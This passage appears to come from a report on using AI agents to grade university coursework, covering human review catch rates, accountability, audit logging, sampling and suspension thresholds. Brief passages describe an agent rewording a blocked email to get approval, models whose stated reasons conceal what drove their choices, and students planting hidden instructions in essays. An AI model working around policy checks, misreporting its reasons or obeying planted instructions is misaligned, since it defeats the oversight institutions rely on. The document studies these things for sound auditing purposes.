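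Seeing a wrong mark therefore seems to matter more than where the mark came from. But the study can't show how much of the gap is due to anchoring, because every teacher saw a suggestion and some may have had their own ideas about partial credit. Goulas and colleagues (2025), in *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, registered a further trial that includes teachers who see no suggestion and teachers who see one with a short explanation. The registry entry, last updated in October 2025, has no results.

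Distrusting AI didn't stop the teachers from deferring to it. Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, quotes Megalokonomou as saying that they rated AI less fair and less competent than a colleague, yet deferred to it more when it graded harshly.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured how often reviewers catch planted errors. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 teaching videos on ten criteria, from 1 to 5, without seeing any AI scores. They then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, stated how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own ratings. The researchers had made 26 of the AI scores wrong by at least two points. They warned the raters that the AI could make mistakes, but didn't tell them that some errors were planted.

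The raters disagreed with the planted errors 44% of the time. They caught 29% of the two-point errors, 41% of the three-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. They also disagreed with 10% of the scores that were right or nearly right. They missed scores that were too low more often than scores that were too high, as the Greek result would suggest, although 26 errors are too few to support a firm conclusion.

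The evidence from education is thin. One study is a survey in which each teacher marked a single exercise, and the other is a small experiment that used teaching videos instead of student work. Neither study had instructors approve an agent's scores for their own students.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a clearer measurement from medicine. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The AI was simulated and made far more errors than a usable product would, so these percentages may not apply to grading.

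### What a 40% catch rate leaves behind

Suppose an agent proposes 2,000 grades and 5% of them are wrong. If reviewers catch 40% of these 100 errors, slightly below the rate in Dong and colleagues' experiment, 60 wrong grades remain. The number of wrong grades remaining is the number of grades proposed, times the agent's error rate, times the share of errors that reviewers miss.

| Share of errors caught | Wrong grades corrected | Wrong grades left |
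|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 80 |
| 40% | 40 | 60 |
| 60% | 60 | 40 |
| 80% | 80 | 20 |
| 95% | 95 | 5 |

Making the agent more accurate can reduce wrong grades as much as improving human review. Halving the agent's error rate to 2.5% would leave 30 wrong grades if reviewers caught the same share of errors as before. With the original agent, reviewers would have to catch 70% of the errors to get the same result.

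Reviewers can also add errors. If they doubt 10% of the 1,900 correct grades, as the raters did with the correct AI scores, they will question 190 correct grades along with the 40 wrong ones. If they fix all 40 but also change more than 40 of the 190 correct grades, or about one in five, the review adds more errors than it removes.

### Four ways to arrange the review

The table compares four arrangements for the same 2,000 grades. It uses invented times of 12 minutes to mark an essay from scratch and three minutes to check a suggested score. It also assumes that reviewers who see the suggestion first catch 40% of errors.

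| Arrangement | Staff time | Agent's errors left | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each suggestion | 100 hours | 60 | Reviewers accept any plausible score |
| Mark first, then see the suggestion | 400 hours | About 4, plus the markers' own errors | Markers rush the first mark |
| Review only flagged cases (16%) | 16 hours | 70 | Nobody sees errors the system was confident about |
| Review a random 10% | 10 hours | 96 | Staff treat a good sample as a check on every grade |

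Having a person approve every suggested grade can be less thorough than it looks, because reviewers may check only whether each score is plausible. If they do, they will correct a zero for a competent essay more reliably than a 14 that should be 18.

Marking before seeing the AI's grade preserves a person's independent judgement. In Dong and colleagues' experiment, raters revised 21% of their own ratings after seeing a planted AI error, and 17% of those revisions moved towards the wrong score, so the error pulled the final rating the wrong way only about 4% of the time. Raters who missed the error were still protected from it, because their own rating stood unless they changed it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found similarly low rates in an identification task in which people answered before seeing AI advice. Members of the US public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice at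 a rate of 9.0%, and military cadets at 3.9%.

This arrangement can also expose the markers' mistakes. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, an agent and a person graded 20 students' exams, and a later review corrected seven of the agent's grades and eleven of the person's.

If a person marks the work before seeing the agent's score, the agent saves no marking time. According to *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026), one physics olympiad exam with about 350 scripts typically takes some 20 graders two and a half days. An agent can still help with other work, such as feedback. In a machine-learning course with 11 teaching assistants and 88 students, Liu and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran a field experiment to test whether AI help leads assistants to give more of the personalized feedback they often skip. The marking software should lock the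 person's mark before showing the agent's score, or a hurried marker may enter a placeholder just to see it.

Reviewing flagged cases depends on the system flagging the grades that are likely to be wrong. *CHiLLER* (Raikote, Miliou and colleagues, 2026) tested a short-answer grader that sends uncertain cases to a teacher. The grader sent 16.1% of 180 answers, which included 75% of the large grading errors. The test was small, so the 75% may rest on very few errors. At the same rates, 75 of the 100 errors in the example would reach a person, who would catch 30 of them.

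The rule for choosing which grades people review also matters. *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends accepting the answers to which the AI gives full credit and having people grade mainly the partly correct or ambiguous ones. That may work for a supervised exam on paper, but it would be a mistake for uploaded essays, because a student who plants hidden instructions is trying to get full marks. The University of Cambridge (2026) suggests flagging work when the AI's mark is far from a human's, which is a better signal but requires a person to mark the work first.

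Reviewing a random sample of grades corrects few of them and is more useful for estimating the error rate, if reviewers mark the work without seeing the agent's scores. If they see the scores and catch only 40% of errors, they will find about four of the ten errors in a sample of 200, and the agent's error rate will appear to be 2% instead of 5%.

The best use of staff time is probably to combine two arrangements, with staff marking only the flagged 16% and doing so from scratch before they see the agent's scores. This takes about 64 hours and leaves roughly 28 of the agent's errors, 25 of them in work that nobody has checked. Approving every suggestion takes 100 hours and leaves 60 errors. The advantage depends heavily on how well the flags work, so an institution should first test them on its own students' work.

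### Measuring and raising the catch rate

An institution can measure the share of wrong grades its reviewers catch by planting errors. Staff take old, anonymous essays with agreed marks, attach wrong scores to some, and mix them all into the review queue, with a block that stops these items from reaching the gradebook. Reviewers should know that this happens but not which items are planted. If they catch 20 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 28% and 54%. The planted errors should include some small ones and some on either side of the pass mark, since using only obvious errors would overstate the catch rate.

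Rejecting a score should take no more effort than accepting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra work. A screen that accepts a score with one click but demands a written reason for changing it therefore discourages corrections. If the institution wants reasons, it can ask for one sentence in both cases. Reviewers should also approve each score separately, because a button that approves a whole class at once lets them accept scores without checking them.

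Warning people that an AI can make mistakes helps somewhat. In an experiment from *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who knew that the AI could make mistakes reported noticing some, compared with 81.6% of the others. But Dong and colleagues' raters also had a warning and still missed more than half of the planted errors.

Time is probably the hardest limit to overcome. A teaching assistant with two hours to approve 200 suggested grades has 36 seconds for each, which isn't enough to read an essay. The department should calculate the time available per grade before it describes the process as human review.

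### Who answers for a grade

Universities normally hold the instructor of record, the person they list as responsible for a course, accountable for its grades. Researchers tend to build their tools on the same assumption. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026), for example, the model proposes scores while the instructor "remains responsible for final grading decisions". The study doesn't test whether instructors can fulfil that responsibility in practice.

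*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the useful condition that one should be able to trace a system's behaviour to a person who understood it and could influence it. An instructor who reads each essay and can change each score meets this condition for individual marks, but a part-time lecturer who receives 300 suggested grades the night before they are due does not. Holding that lecturer responsible mainly protects whoever set up the process.

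Responsibility is better divided according to what each party controls:

- The instructor answers for marks that there was enough time and information to judge.
- The department answers for choosing the agent, testing it, deciding which work people review and giving them time to do it.
- The vendor answers to the institution, under their contract, for faults in the product and for changes it made without notice.

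The institution issues the grade, so it should handle the student's complaint and work out with its staff and the vendor who was at fault, rather than leaving that to the student.

Approving grades without reading the students' work may also weaken a US university's position in court. Judges rarely overturn academic decisions. In *Regents of the University of Michigan v. Ewing* (1985), a case about a student's dismissal, the Supreme Court held that judges should overturn such a decision only if it departs so far from academic norms that the person or committee responsible "did not actually exercise professional judgment". A student whose instructor approved an AI agent's failing mark without reading the exam could argue that nobody exercised professional judgment. No court appears to have ruled on this argument for AI grading.

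### Regular and substantive interaction in distance courses

A federal student aid rule gives US colleges that teach online another reason to keep instructors involved. A course counts as distance education only if it supports regular and substantive interaction between students and instructors. Without that, it is a correspondence course, for which students can get less aid. A college generally loses all access to federal aid if more than half of its courses are correspondence courses, or if at least half of its students are enrolled in them.

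In 2017 the Education Department's inspector general recommended that Western Governors University, a large online institution, return at least $713 million because many of its courses lacked such interaction. The Department decided in 2019 not to demand the money. A more detailed definition of this interaction took effect in July 2021.

Under that definition, interaction is substantive if it engages students in teaching, learning and assessment and includes at least two of the following:

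- direct instruction, which the Department has interpreted as live teaching
- assessing coursework or giving feedback on it
- answering questions about the course content
- leading a group discussion of the content
- another activity that the college's accreditor has approved

To be regular, the interaction must be available on a predictable schedule. An instructor must also monitor students' progress and step in promptly when a student needs help or asks for it.

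The definition describes an instructor as an individual who meets the accreditor's qualifications, so feedback that an agent sends on its own doesn't count as interaction with an instructor. But the definition doesn't forbid software from grading. If an agent marks all the quizzes, a course can still qualify if the instructor teaches live sessions and answers questions. A course without live sessions has fewer other ways to qualify, so feedback from the instructor matters more there.

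It is unsettled whether approving an agent's draft counts as giving feedback. If the instructor reads the essay and edits the comments, the college has a good case that it does, since the definition doesn't say who must write the first draft. If the instructor approves a batch unread, that case is weaker because the student has had little interaction with anyone. The definition's opening words also refer to assessment, so one could argue that an instructor must take some part in it. Until the Department clarifies this, a cautious college would meet the requirement through two other activities rather than rely on approved drafts.

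### When the agent marks better than its reviewers

The argument for removing human review is serious where an agent is measurably more accurate than its reviewers. In *Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI*, teachers classified exam questions by the type of thinking they required, helped by a model that was right 95% of the time. The teachers tended to follow its suggestions, and they classified more accurately with its support. When a model is right that often, reviewers have few errors to correct and could change many right answers to wrong ones.

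More direct evidence comes from medicine. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 doctors. On diagnostic reasoning, doctors who could use a language model scored 76%, doctors without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided doctors. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average, because radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. Unless such mistakes can be corrected, the researchers recommend giving most cases either to a person or to the AI, rather than to a person assisted by AI.

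The argument grows stronger as agents improve. If only 1% of the 2,000 grades are wrong, reviewers who catch 40% of errors will correct 8. If they still doubt 10% of the correct grades, they will question 198 of them. Review then does more harm than good if they wrongly change more than 8 of those 198, or about 4%. The threshold for the less accurate agent was one in five.

But an institution has to show that the agent is more accurate on the task in question. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compared seven recent models with teaching assistants on up to 56 student projects marked out of 100. Every model gave lower marks on average than the assistants, with gaps ranging from 6 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 48 for GPT-6 Sol. Claude Opus 5.5's ranking of the projects was closest to the assistants', but its marks were 41 points lower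 on average. The models graded without a report of how the code ran and with a slightly different rubric, and the assistants may have been generous. Even so, no college could release such marks unreviewed. The marks also err on the low side, and the Greek teachers were slower to correct errors of that kind when the mark came from AI.

Essays have no answer key, so an agent that marks them can at best come closer than a single marker to the consensus of several good markers. This is useful, but the standard is human judgement, so people have to keep marking some essays to maintain it.

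However accurate the grading is, a student who fails can reasonably expect to talk to somebody who has read the work, can explain the decision and has the power to change it. This doesn't require a person to approve every grade beforehand. *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025), which draws on a semester of AI grading in a bioinformatics course, recommends letting students request a manual review, because the models still make occasional errors.

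Student appeals can't replace other checks, since students have little reason to complain about marks that are too high, and some who get marks that are too low won't notice or won't dare to object. If half of the 60 wrong grades in the example are too generous, appeals will probably leave at least those 30 uncorrected. For low-stakes work on which the agent has proved more accurate than its reviewers, a college could reasonably stop approving each score. Reviewers could instead spend the 100 hours it takes to approve 2,000 suggestions marking 500 essays from scratch, starting with appeals and flagged work.

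## Auditing the agent's decisions

Some errors get through even when someone approves each score, and a college may stop approving scores individually for low-stakes work. In an audit, someone who didn't make the original decisions later checks what the agent did and whether it was right. Auditors need reliable logs to find unauthorized changes, and they need people to re-mark some of the work to find authorized scores that are wrong.

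### What to record for each change

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists five things an auditor must be able to establish: what the agent did, in what circumstances, whether it followed the rules, who was responsible, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence. A single missing field can make a rule impossible to check. If a college requires a person to approve every score, but its log has no field for the approver, an auditor can't tell whether anyone broke the rule.

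The table lists what an institution should keep each time an agent enters or changes a score. The last column is based on Instructure's *Grade Change Log API*, which documents Canvas's own record of grade changes.

| What to keep | Example | In Canvas's grade-change log? |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new value | Blank, then 14 | Yes |
| Student, course and assignment | Three ID numbers | Yes |
| Time of the change | 14 October, 21:07 | Yes |
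| Account that made the change | The instructor's | Yes |
| Work that the agent marked | The exact file | Only a version number |
| Rubric | Version 3, with its full text | No |
| Model and prompt | Exact model version and full prompt | No |
| Tool calls | Every request and response | No |
| Agent and session | Essay marker, session 218 | No, only a link to another log |
| Approver | Name, time and the score they saw | No |

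Canvas's log records that a score changed and under whose account, but not how an agent arrived at the score. The institution has to record that itself, preferably in the program that passes the agent's requests to Canvas.

That program should also record the requests it rejects. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, rewords the message and gets a person's approval for the second version. If the log contains only the second email, the auditor can't see that the agent was working around a block. Similarly, a grading agent might submit 50 points for a criterion worth 5, then submit 5 after the first request is rejected. If the log omits the rejected request, the final score looks like an ordinary good mark.

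*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log how an agent broke down its task, which plans it rejected and how retrieved material influenced the agent. It expects the organizations that deploy agents to protect the logs and set up alerts.

Someone who alters a grade may try to alter the log too. Nian and colleagues rank four levels of protection. At the lowest, people with access can edit entries without anyone noticing. At the second, an append-only log prevents them from deleting or reordering entries. At the third, each entry in a hash-chained log contains a short code calculated from the previous entry, so the codes no longer match if someone edits an old entry. At the highest, digital signatures let an outsider verify the entries without trusting the system that produced them. A person who controls an entire hash-chained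 log could recalculate all the codes, so the institution should store a copy of the latest code elsewhere each day.

In Nian and colleagues' test, checking each action beforehand and keeping a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per action, or roughly 17 seconds over 2,000 scores. That delay is too short to justify leaving out these safeguards.

### Whether Canvas can tell an agent from a person

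How well Canvas can identify an agent depends on how the agent connects. Canvas stores a grader ID number with each graded submission. According to Instructure, this number is positive for a real user and negative for an automatic process. For a grading tool connected through LTI, it is the tool's ID number with a minus sign, so an agent that posts scores this way is easy to identify.

Instructure's *LTI Grading Caveats and Best Practices* describes a second method, in which a tool sends grades through the API "as the teacher". The log will then probably name the teacher as the grader. A browser agent leaves even less trace because it works in the teacher's signed-in session.

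An auditor can sometimes learn more about a grade change by looking up its request number in Canvas's page views, a separate log of each account's page visits and API requests. Instructure's *Users API* lists the log's fields, which include the app that generated the access token, the internet address, and the real user if an administrator was acting as somebody else. The auditor can therefore often tell whether a change came through a token or through the teacher's browser. But if two programs have copies of the same token, the auditor may be unable to tell which one made the change.

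Instructure also warns that page views are a best-effort record that occasionally loses or duplicates entries, and that institutions shouldn't use them alone for audits. Administrators can export up to a year of page views, but only for one user at a time. The standard API now covers only the last 30 days, although Instructure has promised new APIs for older data. An institution that wants to rely on this link should save the page views at least once a month.

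Before term, staff can test whether their logs distinguish the agent's grades from those entered by hand. They can have the agent score one dummy student in an unused course, score another themselves, and see whether a colleague can tell from the logs which was which.

Administrators should list the tokens that already exist. Instructure's *Administrative guidelines for managing Inherited Developer Keys* recommends running a report that shows which apps have obtained tokens from users. *Strengthening Security in Canvas*, a post for Instructure by AlexisNast (2025), explains that since October 2025 anyone who creates a token by hand has had to state its purpose, and administrators can see and remove users' tokens. The stated purpose is only what the user typed, so a token labelled "gradebook backup" could still belong to a grading agent.

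GitLab, a platform for software developers, lists each agent session separately, with the agent type, the start time, the number of logged events and the user who triggered the session, according to its *Audit AI events*. Institutions could ask their LMS vendor for the same.

The student information system needs its own log. Oracle's PeopleSoft can save a student's enrolment record before and after each grade change, including changes made by batch processes or direct database commands. But IT staff must first install this function, according to Oracle's *Auditing Grade Changes*, so a registrar should check that it's running before an agent gets access.

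### Why the agent's explanation is weak evidence

The agent's stated reason for a surprising score may not describe what produced it. The reason is still worth keeping, because a person can check it against the essay.

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six models choose the better of two texts and explain the choice. They added made-up labels to the texts, such as a date of 1950 for one and 2025 for the other, and then swapped the labels. Claude 3 Haiku chose the first of two stories 71 percentage points more often when that story had the newer date, but never mentioned the date in its reasons. When GPT-4o compared factual answers, the difference was 30 points, and it never mentioned the date either.

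A model can also mention a factor that has little effect on its decisions. Qwen3-235B mentioned the writer's race in 46% of its reasons for choosing between factual answers, although swapping that label hardly changed its choices. An auditor looking for bias therefore can't rely on what the reasons mention or leave out. These are older models, and choosing between two texts isn't the same as marking one. But models trained to reason step by step also give incomplete reasons. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a study in which such models mentioned a hint in less than 20% of the cases where they had relied on it.

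Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *From Scoring to Explanations*, tested a task closer to grading. Language models rated the quality of teachers' feedback in transcripts of maths lessons from 1 to 7 and listed ten sentences as the most influential. Removing those sentences had a limited and inconsistent effect on the ratings. SHAP, a statistical method that estimates how much each part of a text contributes to a score, was applied to smaller, specially trained models, and removing the sentences it picked typically had a larger effect on their ratings. The language models' lists may still have been right, since a 15-minute transcript may contain many other sentences that support the same rating.

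Separate reasons for each criterion in a rubric may also mislead, because the model may have formed one overall impression and applied it to every criterion. *Inside the Scorer* (Huang, Wang and Hsieh, 2026) examined the internal signals of 25 small models as they scored English tests. When an essay had deliberately bad grammar, strengthening the model's signal for grammar changed the score only slightly more than strengthening its signal for another criterion, such as vocabulary. The difference was about 2% of the effect. Commercial agents use larger models with more training, so they may behave differently. In one of Sunkavalli's tests, scoring each criterion in a separate request halved the overlap between criteria.

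A better test, suggested earlier for explanations to students, is to correct the supposed fault in the essay and have the agent mark it again. The auditor needs the stored essay, rubric and prompt, and the same version of the model. The test shouldn't wait until next year, because vendors withdraw old versions. Sunkavalli lost access to one during the study.

### Reconciling every entry with the official record

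The cheapest audit should come first. An ordinary program can compare every entry, so checking 20,000 takes little more staff time than checking 200:

1. Match each score in the gradebook to an approved proposal from the agent or to a score that a person entered.
2. Recalculate each course total from the scores and their weights.
3. Compare the result with the grade of record in the student information system.
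4. List every difference and have a person explain it.

Most differences will have an innocent cause, such as an instructor rounding 89.6 up to 90 or the registrar approving a late withdrawal.

The first step is essential but easy to leave out. Suppose a reviewer approved a 14, and somebody changed it to 17 before the instructor submitted final grades. The gradebook and the official record will match, but both will be wrong. Only a comparison with the approved score will reveal the change.

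A message that grades transferred successfully doesn't prove that two systems match. Since April 2026, Canvas's Data Sync has sent only the grades that changed after the previous transfer (Instructure, 2026). The sync history marks an assignment with no changes as successful even though no grades were sent. Someone could therefore alter a score in the student information system without the sync history showing a problem. Administrators can order a full transfer, but this would probably overwrite the altered score and destroy the evidence, so they should compare the two systems first.

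Auditors also need a separate copy of the grades that could not have been changed along with the originals. After the 2026 attack on Canvas, *How Higher Education Is Responding to the Canvas LMS Incident* (2026) advised faculty to export gradebooks to a spreadsheet. EDUCAUSE, an association for university technology staff, published this advice to help keep courses running, but auditors can also use a dated export stored outside Canvas.

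### Re-marking a random sample

Reconciliation can't detect a wrong score that the agent was allowed to enter. To find these errors, people have to mark a random sample of the work without seeing the agent's scores.

The sample size depends on the error rate the institution wants to be able to detect. If a share p of the grades is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen grades are all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find at least one error with a probability of 1 − a, auditors need that chance to be no more than a, which means:

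n ≥ ln(a) / ln(1 − p)

For an error rate of 1% and a 95% chance of finding an error, p is 0.01 and a is 0.05. The formula gives 298.1, so the auditors need to check 299 grades. The earlier rule of thumb, that 300 checks without an error suggest a rate below 1%, approximates this result.

| Error rate | Errors among 20,000 grades | Sample for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | 59 |
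| 2% | 400 | 149 |
| 1% | 200 | 299 |
| 0.5% | 100 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 2,995 |

If the auditors find no errors in 299 grades, roughly 200 of the 20,000 could still be wrong. In the Massachusetts case, about 1,400 of 750,000 essays had wrong scores. A random sample of 299 would have had a 43% chance of including at least one of them.

Random samples are particularly bad at finding tampering, because a cheat needs to change only a few grades. If somebody has altered 10 of the 20,000 grades, a sample of 299 has about a 14% chance of including any of them. Auditors would have to re-mark about 5,200 essays to raise that chance to 95%, so they should use full reconciliation to look for tampering.

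The formula assumes that auditors recognize every wrong grade in the sample. If they recognize only 80%, they need 373 essays instead of 299. The formula also works poorly when errors are concentrated. If the agent misreads the question in one small assignment, it may misgrade every essay in it, and the sample could miss that assignment. Auditors should therefore add a few essays from each assignment the agent hasn't marked before.

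They also have to decide what counts as wrong, since two good markers often differ by a mark or two. Exam boards use a tolerance, which is a range of acceptable marks. In an example from Tes, a British education magazine, the range for one answer is 13 to 16 out of 20. For long answers, boards sometimes have a second examiner mark without knowing the first mark. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, a third marker decides, according to Ofqual (2018), England's exam regulator. A college can do the same with the agent as the first marker, and count an error only when the third marker's decision puts the agent's score outside the tolerance.

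If the auditors find six such errors among 299 essays, the best estimate of the error rate is 2%, but a rate from about 1% to 4% is plausible. In 20,000 grades, that would be about 200 to 800 errors, so the institution would need to look for a pattern before deciding how much to re-mark.

### Inserting pre-marked work

A college can use random samples to see how the agent has been marking, but usually only weeks later. British exam boards check their examiners faster by adding "seeds" to the answers they mark. Seeds are answers that senior examiners have already marked. *Marking consistency metrics* (2016) explains that examiners don't know when a seed will arrive, and that their mark for it doesn't count towards the student's result. WJEC, a Welsh exam board, uses eight seeds for each question.

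An examiner who strays too far from the agreed marks has to stop marking, and Schools Week reports that they can't continue until they have retrained. Ofqual says that examiners who repeatedly have to stop on the same question may be permanently barred from marking it, and someone else takes over the work.

Seed essays test the agent's marking, so they need correct human marks. A college can reuse them if the agent starts a new session for each essay, because it will have no memory of them, whereas a person might recognize them. The college should submit seeds through the same upload page as real work, under dummy student accounts, so that they also test whether the agent opens files correctly. The wrong scores that an institution plants in the approval queue test reviewers instead.

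Seeds can also show whether a change in average scores comes from the agent or the students. The seeds and their human marks never change, so only a change in the agent can move their scores. Suppose the average essay score falls from 65 to 60 between autumn and spring. If the seeds still get their old scores, the new students wrote weaker essays or had a harder assignment. If the seeds' scores also fall by five marks, the agent has become harsher. *Who Drifted* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI systems that evaluate other AI systems.

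A new model version can disrupt pass marks in particular. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), two versions of a model named Opus rated research papers. The versions agreed on only 32 of 56 papers when judged by their raw ratings, but on about 46 when each selected its own top 30%. A college shouldn't grade by selecting a top percentage, though, because the same share of students would pass however well or badly they had done. It should use its seeds to adjust the new version's scores, or keep the old version until the end of term.

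The main difference from human examiners is how many scripts a failed seed puts in doubt. When an examiner fails a seed, the board has to check only that person's scripts, but if one agent marks everything, the board has to doubt every essay marked since the last successful check. The college should therefore hold back each week's scores until that week's seeds have passed.

### Checking where problems are most likely

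Auditors can find more problems by checking the cases where errors do the most harm or where tampering is most likely. But they can't use the error rate from these checks to estimate the rate for all grades, because the selected cases aren't typical.

Auditors can compare how many students got each score near the pass mark. If the pass mark is 50, roughly as many students should normally get 49 as 50. If 3 students get 49 and 31 get 50, something is raising scores to the pass mark. It may be a lenient instructor, so the auditor should compare the pattern with earlier years before suspecting the agent.

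Any grade change made after the grading deadline should match a request that the registrar approved. Canvas's log can also show changes to final-grade overrides, which instructors use to replace the calculated course grade. According to Instructure's *Grade Change Log*, a search has to name at least one course, assignment, student or grader. The auditor's program therefore can't retrieve every late change in the university at once and has to search one course at a time.

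Large batches need a different test, because legitimate grading also produces many changes within a minute. The program can first check the batch against the approved list, then compare each student's new score with their earlier average. Good students usually do well again, so the two should be correlated. If the agent has shifted a list by one row, the correlation will largely disappear.

Comparing groups of students requires more essays. A group that makes up 5% of students will contribute only about 15 essays to a sample of 299, far too few to detect a small bias. Auditors can select extra essays from the group or, if the model and prompt haven't changed, combine samples from several terms.

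McConahay advises registrars to watch for procedural drift, in which small errors add up over time. An agent that handles transfer credit might treat slightly more courses as equivalent each term without any single decision looking strange. Comparing each term's approval rate with those of previous terms could reveal this.

All these checks will also flag innocent cases. If auditors test 100 courses and each has a 5% chance of looking unusual by luck, about five will.

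### Who should do the audit

The people who chose or set up the agent have an interest in its success, so they shouldn't pick the sample or judge the results. At a university, the registrar or internal audit office could draw the sample, and instructors from other courses in the same subject could mark it. A small college with only one history instructor could exchange samples with another college. The auditors need an account that can read the logs but not change them, and they should report to someone senior to the head of the AI project.

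The auditors' own marking also needs checking. OCR, another exam board, tests its team leaders and principal examiners as well as its ordinary examiners. A college can put a few seeds into the auditors' sample to check whether a surprising result comes from a harsh auditor.

England's exam system also has outside checks. Exam boards send the regulator, Ofqual, data from their live monitoring of markers, following the guide *Quality of marking*. Ofqual can act when reviews go wrong. Its *Notice of Intention to impose a Monetary Penalty* concerned the exam board Pearson's reviews of marking between 2016 and 2019. Universities don't seem to have a similar outside check on AI grading, which makes independence within the institution more important.

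Auditors may also depend on the vendor. After the Canvas attack, several universities told EDUCAUSE they were waiting for clearer information about the scope of the breach before taking formal action. Many members wanted guidance on accessing logs and on forensic validation (technical checks of what the attacker had done).

Contracts should entitle the institution to complete logs in a usable format within a few working days. Staff can test this in the first month by asking the vendor for everything it holds on one score. If a product combines agents from several companies, the Singapore Consensus makes whoever runs the system that coordinates them responsible for keeping their logs consistent. Because these logs are the vendor's evidence about its own product, the institution's own record of the requests that reached its gradebook is a useful check on them.

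### Keeping logs without keeping everything

Keeping the agent's prompts as evidence for audits and complaints conflicts with students' privacy, because a year of prompts may contain thousands of essays, some about illness or family trouble.

The Ohio State University faced this conflict when it switched LMSs. *Be Sure to Save D2L Data You Might Need*, an older notice from the university, told staff to keep grade-related data for only two terms after the term in which they recorded it. They could then delete it with an approved certificate from the university's archives.

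An institution can reduce the conflict by splitting the log. It can keep a short record of each change for as long as it keeps other grade-change records, with the old and new values, the versions of the model, prompt and rubric, and the approver. It can delete the essays, full prompts and tool calls after two terms, or when the appeal period ends if that is later, unless a law or an open request requires it to keep them longer. The short record should include a digital fingerprint of the essay (a code calculated from the file), so that if a student produces the essay three years later, staff can confirm it's the same file the agent marked.

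### When to suspend the agent

It's better to decide beforehand what would justify stopping the agent, because stopping it in the last week of term will always be inconvenient. There seems to be no published standard for agents that assign grades, so the thresholds below are suggestions.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| One change that the agent had no permission to make | Suspend the agent immediately |
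| One score that skipped a required approval | Suspend the agent immediately |
| Missing log entries | Suspend write access until staff find the cause |
| Four or more of 20 seeds outside the tolerance | Stop marking and hold all scores since the last successful check |
| Seven or more clear errors in a sample of 299 | Stop marking and look for a pattern |
| A new model version that nobody has tested | Suspend marking until it passes the seeds |

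A single unauthorized change is enough to show that a technical limit has failed, and the same gap may allow many more. One wrong mark is weaker evidence of a problem, because even a good marker makes some mistakes.

The threshold of four seeds is a compromise between false alarms and missed faults. Suppose 5% of the agent's scores normally fall outside the tolerance. In a random batch of 20 seeds, four or more will fall outside it by chance 1.6% of the time. If a fault raises the true rate to 30%, the check will catch it 89% of the time. Raising the threshold to five would reduce false alarms to 0.3%, but it would also reduce the chance of catching that fault to 76%.

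If a college accepts an error rate of 1%, it should expect about three clear errors in a sample of 299. Seven or more would suggest that the true rate is higher, because a 1% rate would produce that many only about 3% of the time.

One named person should have the authority to suspend the agent without asking the department that uses it, and should know how to do so. For example, removing a token from Canvas doesn't stop an agent that connects through LTI. The agent should restart only after staff have found the cause and it has passed a new set of seeds. If it fails twice on the same kind of assignment, people should mark that kind for the rest of the term, as exam boards do when an examiner keeps failing on one question.

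### A one-term audit plan

The plan below is for a university whose agent scores 20,000 essays in a 15-week term. Marking an essay takes 12 minutes, as in the earlier examples, and the other times are rough estimates.

| When | Task | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|
| Before term | List existing tokens and test what the logs show | 6 |
| Before term | Write and test the reconciliation program | 20 |
| Before term | Have two people mark 40 seeds and a third settle ten disagreements | 18 |
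| Every week | Explain the differences that reconciliation finds (1 hour) | 15 |
| Every week | Check the seed results (20 minutes) | 5 |
| Every week | Check pass lines, late changes, batches and student groups (2 hours) | 30 |
| Weeks 5, 10 and 15 | Re-mark about 100 essays blind each time, 299 in total | 60 |
| Weeks 5, 10 and 15 | Have a third marker settle 45 disagreements in total | 9 |
| After final grades | Reconcile all courses with the student information system | 8 |
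| After final grades | Write the report and decide on next term | 8 |
| **Total** | | **179** |

Spreading the sample over three dates lets staff find most problems before the scores become official grades. Staff need to finish the last batch before instructors submit final grades.

For comparison, approving all 20,000 suggestions at three minutes each would take 1,000 hours, and marking the essays from scratch would take 4,000. A second term should take less time, perhaps 150 hours, because the program and most of the seeds already exist.

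Audits use up a larger share of the time an agent saves at smaller institutions, because the sample shrinks very little. With only 2,000 essays, auditors still need to re-mark 277 to have a 95% chance of finding an error if 1% of the scores are wrong. The whole audit might take 130 hours, about a third of the 400 it would take to mark every essay by hand. A small college could settle for detecting an error rate of 2%, which takes 143 essays and about 29 hours of marking. It might also decide that the agent saves too little time to be worth auditing.

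## Correcting grades, transcripts and credentials after release

An audit may find a wrong grade only after the institution has released it. Staff can correct the entry in the student information system in a minute, but the employers, universities, licensing boards and governments that received the old transcripts still have them. These recipients have probably made their decisions already and have no reason to look again.

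The institution may not know who has copies of a record. The registrar can list the transcripts the office sent, but students also forward their own, and background-check companies pass results to employers. Correcting the record is therefore usually much easier than reaching the people who relied on the incorrect version.

### The IELTS results corrected in 2025

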